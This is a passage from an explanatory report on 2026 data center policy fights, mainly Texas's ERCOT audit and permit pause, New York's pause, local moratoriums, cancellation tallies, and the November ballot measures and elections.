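- **Base load:** ERCOT or the local utility has already studied the project enough, and it keeps the grid capacity it received from that work.
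- **Studied load:** the project needs further study in Batch Zero before ERCOT can allocate capacity to it.
- **Excluded load:** the project must wait for a later round.

The study's results were due on April 9, 2027. In a June explainer, ERCOT (2026) gives the protection for base load as one reason the industry members of its advisory committee unanimously backed the rules. Developers who had already spent money on studies would not have to start again.

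### The directive of August 3

Abbott had recently been one of the industry's best-known supporters. In November 2025 he said he wanted Texas to be an "epicenter of AI development". But on June 10, 2026, he told PUCT to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026). PUCT's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, replied on July 17, listing steps already taken and asking that the legislature give the agencies more authority.

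In his August 3 letter to Gleeson and ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, Abbott (2026) ordered an audit of all data centers going through interconnection before any more could move forward. He gave the size of the queue as the main reason. He also complained that some data centers had failed to answer a PUCT survey of their water and power use, which state law required. The audit had to collect new information from each project:

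- tax breaks, grants and other public money that it receives or expects
- its yearly and peak electricity use, and any plans to generate its own power
- its yearly and peak water use, the source of the water and the cooling technology
- measures to protect neighbors, such as noise control, setbacks and traffic improvements
- who owns and controls it

Abbott wrote that the state must deny a grid connection to any project that does not comply.

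ERCOT announced the same day that it would miss the August 7 deadline for sorting projects. It had planned to check developers' claims, but only after telling them their categories. The directive put the checks first, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). Much of the audit would therefore have taken place without Abbott's letter, but the letter stopped approvals during the audit and added the questions about water, taxes and neighbors.

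### How the audit works

ERCOT (2026) presented its plan to PUCT on August 20. ERCOT would first check whether each project qualifies for Batch Zero. Depending on their category, developers had already sworn that they controlled the site, had ordered equipment with long delivery times or had hired a general contractor. ERCOT would ask for evidence, such as purchase orders, contracts and bank statements, and inspect some of the sites due to connect before April 2027. Developers also have to disclose similar requests elsewhere, which should help expose duplicates. A project that does not respond or pass loses its place in Batch Zero.

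Of the first 290 computer models ERCOT reviewed to see how projects would behave on the grid, only about 18% were initially acceptable. The low share is weak evidence that the other projects were speculative, because developers had submitted their data in very different forms and had 24 days to fix any problems.

The state has much weaker powers over the second part, the community impact review, which covers most of the questions in Abbott's letter. At a Texas House committee hearing on August 19, regulators conceded that they had no explicit authority over these subjects and would rely on voluntary statements from developers, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Five days earlier, Gibson Dunn had told its clients that answers would be mandatory. ERCOT planned a confidential version of its report that would name the projects that did not respond. The plan set out no penalty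 for an honest answer that neighbors would dislike, so a developer could report heavy water use and still qualify for Batch Zero.

### Which projects escape the Texas pause

ERCOT stopped giving final approval to draw power from the grid to data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. The pause most immediately affected 17 projects that were due to connect by the end of 2026 and had finished every other step in ERCOT's process. Their combined peak demand would reach 6,608 MW over five years.

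Many others could carry on:

- Data centers that were already operating were unaffected.
- Factories and other large users could still get approval.
- Data centers between 25 and 75 MW could connect through their local utility, although they had to answer the community impact questions. In April there were 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of this size waiting, with a total demand of about 8,766 MW.
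- Data centers below 25 MW had neither the pause nor the questions to deal with.
- Sites that generate all their own power and have no grid connection generally fell outside the process.

A new 70 MW data center could therefore have connected in Texas during the pause, but it could not have obtained a new state environmental permit in New York. Texas developers could also keep building while they waited for power, which is why Gibson Dunn wrote that the directive was "not a moratorium on data center development".

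ERCOT also tried to limit the delay. Before a large project can connect, ERCOT must include it in a quarterly study of the grid's stability, which is normally open only to projects with a final category. On August 20, PUCT let ERCOT include projects with a provisional category. Six projects, totaling 1,959 MW, were expected to benefit in the first of these studies, and up to 17 more, totaling 6,874 MW, in the second. Without this exception, these projects could have missed their planned connection dates in the first half of 2027 even if they passed the audit.

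### Why some reports counted 300 projects and others 1,800

*Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) gives a much smaller count than TechSpot (2026), which reported in its headline that Texas was pausing 1,800 data center projects. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* shows that the two numbers describe different groups.

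| Number of projects | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| About 1,800 | Everything waiting for a connection to the ERCOT grid |
| More than 400 | Large and medium projects that could receive the community impact questions |
| 250–300 | Large projects whose place in Batch Zero ERCOT would check |
| 17 | Large data centers and cryptocurrency mines that needed only final approval to connect by the end of 2026 |

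The middle two figures come from Weber (2026), *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*, and they fit ERCOT's numbers. Adding the 157 medium projects to the 250 to 300 large ones gives 407 to 457. The exact total should be a little lower because some of the large projects are not data centers.

About 300 is a better estimate of how many projects the audit held up than TechSpot's 1,800, which is a fair measure of the whole interconnection queue. Abbott's letter covered every data center going through interconnection, but projects outside Batch Zero were already waiting for a later study and had no approval coming soon. The 1,800 also includes some projects that are not data centers.

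### The Texas pause on environmental permits

The Annenberg release of August 11 described Texas as having paused state environmental permits, but Texas had not yet done so. It had paused only grid approvals.

Abbott ordered the permit pause on September 21, in a letter to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality. Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, quotes him as writing that the agency "will issue no permits sought by data center projects" until the projects completed two audits, one by ERCOT and one by the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply. Abbott argued that the environmental agency would need the results to judge future applications. The order also covered data centers that generate all their own power, which the August directive had generally not covered.

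The agency and its critics disagree about how strictly it followed the order. Baddour (2026) reported on October 20, in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, that the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker had counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott announced a moratorium. The agency replied that it was complying, Foxhall (2026) reported in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*. Both sides could have a point if some of the 35 actions were intermediate steps rather than final permits. By the next day the agency had disabled its online filing system, which made it harder for outsiders to check.

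### The pauses compared

| | New York permits | Texas grid approvals | Texas permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start (2026)** | July 14 | August 3 | September 21 |
| **Legal instrument** | Executive order | Governor's letter to PUCT and ERCOT | Governor's letter to the environmental agency |
| **Threshold** | 50 MW | 75 MW | All data centers seeking permits |
| **Duration** | Up to one year | No fixed limit | No fixed limit; over by November 17 |
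| **Stated purpose** | Write standards for power, water, the environment and local benefits | Protect the grid, check applications and inform the legislature | Use the audit results in permit decisions |
| **What ends it** | The state's environmental review, or the end of the year | The end of ERCOT's audit | The end of both audits, according to the order |

New York paused permits to write new rules, while Texas paused approvals mainly to check which projects met its existing rules. Unless the legislature acts, a data center that passes the Texas audit could be as large and noisy, and use as much water, as the developer originally planned.

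The Texas letter also has a less certain legal basis, because Abbott did not cite a law that lets a governor halt grid connections. The pause took effect because ERCOT followed his instructions and PUCT excused it from its own deadlines. The agencies could easily lift the pause by resuming approvals, without a vote of the legislature. Hochul's order is more formal, but she or a later governor could withdraw it just as quickly. The New York bill would be harder to undo because only another law could repeal it.

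### Arguments for and against the pauses

NY Renews (2026), a coalition that backed the New York bill, cited the familiar complaints about water, pollution, jobs and electricity bills. These complaints support regulation in general. The case for a pause is that a data center approved this year may run for decades under rules the state already considers inadequate. New York received 8 GW of requests in a single year, so it could have committed much of its spare capacity before it finished writing better rules.

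The pauses hurt developers mainly by delaying projects. A finished building without power earns nothing while the owner pays interest on it, and the chips inside lose value as newer ones come out. The Texas audit also delayed ERCOT's long-term forecast of electricity demand, which influences where utilities build new lines. A project left out of that forecast could wait longer even after it passes the audit. Developers may also respond to a pause in one state by building in another, where the data center will use just as much electricity. If a project left New York, the state would avoid the local effects but lose the jobs and tax revenue.

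The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, supported using the Texas audit to separate real projects from speculative ones, according to Argus Media. Companies with funding and customers have good reason to want this, because every doubtful request ERCOT removes leaves more room on the grid for them.

That enthusiasm made some observers suspicious. Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics* that policy watchers questioned whether the audit would do much to slow growth. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called the directive "all hat and no cattle" and asked for laws instead. State representative Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent in the November election, said it was too little, too late. Webb (2026) reported in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* that she wanted a full moratorium until the legislature could meet.

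### Where the pauses stood in early December

New York's pause was still in force and could last until July 14, 2027. The state does not appear to have published the final impact statement. This does not indicate a problem, because the state normally has to release a draft and take comments first.

Texas's environmental agency had resumed work on data center permits by November 17, two weeks after Abbott lost his bid for reelection (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) attributes the resumption to the completion of ERCOT's audit and mentions a major permit for SpaceX.

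The audit was probably not complete. ERCOT sent utilities provisional categories for their projects on September 3 and was still revising its questions to developers in mid-October. Its verification page, *Large Load Integration* (2026), listed no results on December 1. Under the August schedule, ERCOT will file two reports on December 10, one on which projects qualify for Batch Zero and one on community impacts. PUCT will discuss them on December 17. ERCOT may have finished collecting answers by mid-November, which could explain the confusion. It is unclear why the environmental agency resumed without waiting for the reports that Abbott had wanted it to consider.

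Besides permits, a large data center needs ERCOT's final approval to draw power. Batch Zero projects of 75 MW or more lack that approval until ERCOT finishes checking the batch. In August, ERCOT had not asked to move the April 9 deadline for the Batch Zero study, but said it might have to.

Hinojosa won the election and takes office in January. Focal News, a small outlet and a weak source for the details, reports that she has promised a new moratorium. The promise matches what she called for in August. She could try to impose a pause by letter, as Abbott did, or ask the legislature to pass one, which would be harder to challenge.

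The Texas legislature also meets in January, and PUCT plans to ask it for more authority over data centers, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). That could turn the community impact questions into requirements. A senior member of the House State Affairs Committee plans a bill to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centers, and told the August hearing that he expects it to pass. Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026) reports that the exemption cost the state $14.6 million in the 2014–15 budget period and will cost an estimated $3.3 billion in 2028–29. In New York, Hochul has talked with lawmakers, whose approval she would need, about ending similar tax breaks.

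## Whether opposition stops projects or decides elections

To stop a data center, opponents have to persuade a body with the power to refuse it, usually a city council, a county board or a state agency. A typical dispute begins when a developer asks to rezone some land. Residents object at hearings, and officials approve the project, reject it or adopt a moratorium while they write rules. If officials reject the project, the developer can challenge the decision in court, change the design, try another site or withdraw.

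### Hill County, Texas

In the spring of 2026, several data center builders approached rural Hill County, outside Dallas, within a few weeks. On May 12 the county commissioners heard hours of testimony against the projects, then put new data centers and energy storage on hold for up to a year. Insurance Journal's *Dallas Exurb Hits Pause on Data Centers in Rare Texas Rebuke* (2026) reports that the commissioners feared for the local water supply and quality of life. Commissioner Jim Holcomb said developers were "coming faster than we can keep up with." The moratorium appears to have been the first by any Texas county.

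On May 27 a developer, RCM Hill, sued the county in federal court for $100 million. The company had contracts to buy more than 800 acres, according to *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein, 2026). RCM Hill argued that the county had "exceeded its lawful powers" and that the pause threatened its ability to meet state requirements for a grid connection. A one-year pause would have lasted well past July, when developers had to submit data for ERCOT's Batch Zero study.

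On June 4, after 23 days, the commissioners voted unanimously to end the moratorium and adopt a checklist for developers instead. Rivas Valenzuela (2026) reports in *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* that the new policies require more openness from large projects.

County Judge Shane Brassell still called the moratorium a success. He said some of the "less desirable" projects had left the county, and that officials had gained time to write the checklist and learn about projects they hadn't known of. But he acknowledged that it had not stopped everything. Nobody has shown whether the developers who left gave up or went to another county.

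Hill County's position was weak because Texas counties, unlike cities, generally don't have zoning powers. Goldenstein reports that almost half of the data centers planned in Texas would be outside city limits, compared with 12% of existing ones. *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats* (Arauz Peña, 2026) describes legal threats against other counties that tried to slow construction. In Hood County, however, a judge in July dismissed a lawsuit by developers seeking automatic approval of two projects (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). The ruling let the county continue its review but did not block either project.

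Disputes in other states have ended in different ways. Fortune (2026) reports that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it. According to Clark and Halsey, Amazon withdrew from Project Blue in Tucson, Arizona, because of local concerns about water. In Lordstown, Ohio, the developer of a $3.6 billion project sued the village, claiming that it had changed the rules after receiving the plans. Goochland County, Virginia, created a special technology zone to avoid a fight over each approval.

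### How many places have restricted data centers

Counts of local restrictions from the summer of 2026 range from 54 to more than 530, mainly because the organizations count different things.

| Organization | Date (2026) | Places | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Policy Center | July 29 | 54 | Local moratoriums |
| National League of Cities | August | At least 76 | Moratoriums and permanent bans, including failed attempts |
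| Heatmap Pro | August | More than 530 | Counties and municipalities that restricted or banned construction |

S&P Global cites the first figure. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports the second and warns that the true number is probably higher. NationofChange gives the third.

Heatmap's total is larger partly because it includes more kinds of rules. Earlier in the year, Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* counted just over 60 places with "some form of moratorium or restrictive ordinance". An ordinance that limits a building's size or noise could qualify even if developers can still build. The increase from just over 60 to 530 in well under a year probably reflects a real surge, but a more thorough search could account for some of it.

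Even 530 is a small share of the nearly 39,000 U.S. counties, cities, towns and townships. But most of these have never received a proposal, so the share is a poor measure of how often opponents win.

Moratoriums also expire. Most last 6 to 12 months, according to *Moratorium Nation*, an open inventory of local pauses on various kinds of development. A running total of moratoriums can therefore include places where developers are free to apply again. Other moratoriums lead to permanent rules. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* gives the example of Groton, Connecticut, which passed a one-year moratorium and later banned data centers larger than 12,500 square feet.

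*Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that local officials mostly use moratoriums to write standards. Montgomery County, Maryland, for example, imposed an 18-month pause on permits for data centers of 25 MW or more while it works on long-term rules. But a developer in a hurry may not care whether the stop is temporary. CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?* quotes the view that, at the speed the industry builds, a moratorium "might as well be a ban".

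Many restrictions do not block any proposed project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists places that acted before anyone had proposed a data center there. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring towns. These rules may keep developers from applying, but a count of blocked projects would not include that effect.

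### Blocked, delayed and canceled projects

Three organizations publish national figures on projects that faced opposition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* combines blocked and delayed projects in one total. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers only projects that developers canceled after sustained local opposition. The climate company Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, counts projects that community opposition stopped.

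| Organization | Period | Included | Projects | Value (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 |
| Data Center Watch | Jan–Mar 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 |
| Data Center Watch | Apr–Jun 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 |
| Heatmap Pro | Jan–Sep 2026 | Canceled | – | $260 |
| Heatmap Pro | Jul–Sep 2026 | Canceled | – | $130 |
| Relae | Jul–Sep 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 |

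Fortune cites Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead analyst, for the 2025 figures. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports the second-quarter results. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's project count, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives what appears to be the matching dollar value. Johnson's article puts the total since 2024 at "$271 million", which must be a slip for billion, since a single large data center costs more than that.

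For the same three months, Heatmap's total is about twice Relae's. The sources don't explain the gap, but a few huge projects that Relae missed or excluded could account for much of it, since its 16 projects average $4 billion each. A few large projects can also change a quarter's total greatly, which makes the quarterly trend unreliable. Data Center Watch's total fell by almost half between the first and second quarters, while polls showed opposition rising.

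Heatmap Pro compiles its figures by continuously surveying public officials and searching regulatory filings and local news. Heatmap considers its total of $260 billion in canceled investment an undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. If the rest were as large on average, the total would be about $430 billion ($260 billion divided by 0.6). That estimate is probably too high, since developers tend to disclose the planned investment for their biggest projects.

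The dollar values measure planned spending, not actual spending. A developer can announce a $10 billion campus before finding a customer or a source of power and lose little by canceling it.

Adding delays to cancellations can also count the same project twice. Suppose residents delay a $2 billion project in March, and in June the developer withdraws it and builds it in the next county. Adding up the quarterly totals of blocked and delayed projects could give $4 billion of disruption. Counting only cancellations would give $2 billion, even though the country would still get the data center. The AI Now Institute warns that developers may respond to local restrictions by moving to nearby places with weaker rules. None of the national totals shows how often this happens.

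The cause of a cancellation can also be uncertain. Heatmap's definition requires opposition to come before the cancellation, but the developer may also have failed to get power or financing. According to Heatmap, about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026 were canceled, up from about 40% in an earlier review that Gizmodo covered. Some of the canceled projects would have failed without opposition. Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), which examined 46 canceled, stalled or withdrawn projects, still attributes the growth in cancellations largely to opposition.

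### Construction continued

The largest technology companies are expected to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 on data centers and AI, according to Heatmap. The $260 billion in canceled projects is about a third of that, but construction did not necessarily fall by a third, because developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years and much of the $800 billion pays for chips and other equipment.

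The two largest sites in Epoch AI's November ranking had a combined IT power of nearly 2 GW, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus alone should exceed that in 2028. Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced guarantees of more than $100 billion in August for an 8 GW project in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Ohio also had more ballot measures on data centers that fall than any other state.

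Analysts disagree about how many projects are running late. In a February report covered by Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the world's data center projects due in 2026 could face delays. The firm cited local opposition and shortages of power and grid equipment. Up to 11 GW of the planned capacity showed no sign of construction.

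The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes that estimate. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline took developers' announcements at face value. Sightline counted about 5 GW of American capacity under construction for 2026, but SemiAnalysis used satellite images and found more than that at the sites of just two companies. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that the biggest companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent.

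Knuhtsen and colleagues think opponents mostly defeat speculative projects that have no equipment on order and no agreement for power. The four Indiana counties they name as having passed moratoriums had no data centers. Opponents rarely kill a well-funded project, in their view, but can delay one badly. Their main example is Project Jupiter, a campus for Oracle in Doña Ana County, New Mexico:

- The state received about 7,155 comments on the planned gas turbines and ordered a public hearing.
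- Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and proposed fuel cells instead.
- The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land.

Oracle expected to deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis now expects the campus to get its first power in 2029. Opposition slowed each step, but the missing pipeline would have been a serious problem even without opposition.

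SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to the industry and has an interest in discrediting rivals, though its criticism of the Sightline figures is specific and plausible. Its stable forecast for 2026 is weaker evidence about later years. A data center can take more than four years from the purchase of land to completion, so most of those opening in 2026 got their approvals before the public turned against data centers. If the cancellations of 2026 reduce capacity, the effect should appear around 2028 or later.

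The biggest companies can also avoid some local fights. Clark and Halsey argue that these companies prefer to expand existing campuses, and that grid connections are a greater obstacle for them than local approval. Smaller developers who need new sites are more exposed to local opposition. Clark and Halsey wrote this in February, when they could cite only 25 cancellations in all of 2025, so local approval may have become a bigger obstacle since.

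### National politicians and the power pledge

President Trump wants communities to accept data centers. "You can't fight it. You have to go with it," he told executives and governors at the Environmental Protection Agency on July 23, adding that places with data centers would be "rich". Boak and Daly (2026) report in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* that the administration's pledge on power costs had by then been signed by at least 187 companies, among them 27 developers of data centers and 55 utilities, as well as by 23 governors.

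The voluntary agreement is called the Ratepayer Protection Pledge (Pineda, 2026, *Trump administration touts more support for reducing datacenter power costs*). Trump promised that it would lower electricity bills because data centers would generate their own power and send the surplus to the grid. Boak and Daly note that this may not be enough to offset rising demand.

On October 21, two weeks before the midterm elections, Trump went further, writing in a social media post that new large data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" (Quasim, 2026, *Trump tells US tech companies to power their own data centers*). It is unclear what would enforce the mandate, since a post is not a law or a regulation. On-site power would ease demand on the grid, but it usually means burning gas, which can provoke more local opposition.

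Trump also urged companies to pay nearby residents a "dividend". Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reports on a poll of 2,500 registered voters in early to mid-October, which suggests that the idea has limited appeal. Most respondents would refuse a one-time payment of any size. Among those who named a price, the median was about $10,000, the same as in the University of Virginia's June survey. The average was much higher, at $146,000, because many people entered the maximum of $999,999.

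Heatmap writes that Trump's proposal "appears to have backfired", but the interviews took place before his October 21 post, so they can't show how people reacted to it. An actual offer went badly in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, where the developer NorthPoint proposed paying residents $10,000 each and some residents compared it to a bribe.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting data center development nationwide. A national halt would prevent developers from moving projects to another state, though not to another country. The proposal would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto to become law.

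Representative Josh Riley of New York introduced a narrower bill, the Fair Data Act, on August 20. It would write the pledge's main promise into law by requiring data centers to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that utilities in seven states in the PJM region won approval in 2024 for 130 transmission projects whose only purpose was to connect private data centers. The projects cost about $4.3 billion, and customers in general paid more than 95% of that, according to NationofChange.

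### The ballot measures of November 3

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures related to data centers on November 3, and the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, measures, lists the results:

| Decision | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
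| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Required a public vote on certain projects | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Approved a nonbinding statement against data centers | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected a nonbinding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
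| Refused to allow data centers on certain land | 5 | Wilmington, Ohio (4); Boulder City, Nevada |
| Rejected terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |
| Rejected a review requirement for large developments | 1 | Harwood, North Dakota |

Harwood was the exception. Its measure covered other kinds of development as well, so voters may not have been thinking mainly of data centers.

Opponents had also won all six local votes held earlier in the year. Those votes bring the total to 47, the number in Lundry's comparison of ballot wording, so the comparison probably included them. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to decide more measures in December.

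The results are strong evidence that opposition persists when people vote and the decision has consequences. But these towns were not a random sample. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio, and a measure usually reaches the ballot because a developer has proposed a data center or residents have organized against one. Support for limits would probably be lower where nobody has raised the issue. Nine of the 40 results were also nonbinding, and a ban in one town does not stop a developer from building just outside it.

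The Grove City measure shows how voters can gain lasting power over projects without banning them. Any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 MW of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day now needs approval in a public vote as well as from the council.

### Candidates who ran against data centers

In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown won the U.S. Senate race after making data centers a central issue and calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Abbott after calling for a full moratorium.

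Neither victory proves that data centers decided the race, because Democrats did well almost everywhere. Bonatesta reports that by November 5 Democrats had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures and increased their numbers in 54 chambers, while Republicans had not gained in any. A Democrat who never mentioned data centers could also expect to do better than usual that year. Brown and Hinojosa also had other issues to run on.

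In late November, Rasmussen Reports wrote that opposition to data centers had a "huge impact" on the midterms. Like the exit polls, its poll measured opposition to local data centers, not how many people changed their vote because of them. Most Republicans in the CBS poll opposed a local data center, but many of them presumably voted for Republican candidates anyway.

The issue could still have decided a close race. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so if 1% of voters had switched to Brown because of data centers, the margin would have moved by 2 points. A poll of 1,000 people could easily miss such a small group.

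Comparing similar places would provide better evidence. If data centers reduced the Republican vote, the party's candidates should have lost more ground near proposed sites than in similar areas with no project. Researchers would also have to compare Republican candidates who supported the projects with those who opposed them, since the issue should have hurt the supporters more. Interviewing the same voters before and after the campaign would also help, if the first interviews took place before the candidates made data centers an issue.

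Before the midterms, Data Center Watch saw "limited evidence" that a candidate's position on data centers consistently determines who wins. The elections gave politicians more reason to believe that it does. Even if that belief is wrong, it could affect construction, because officials who expect to lose votes over a data center are more likely to reject it.
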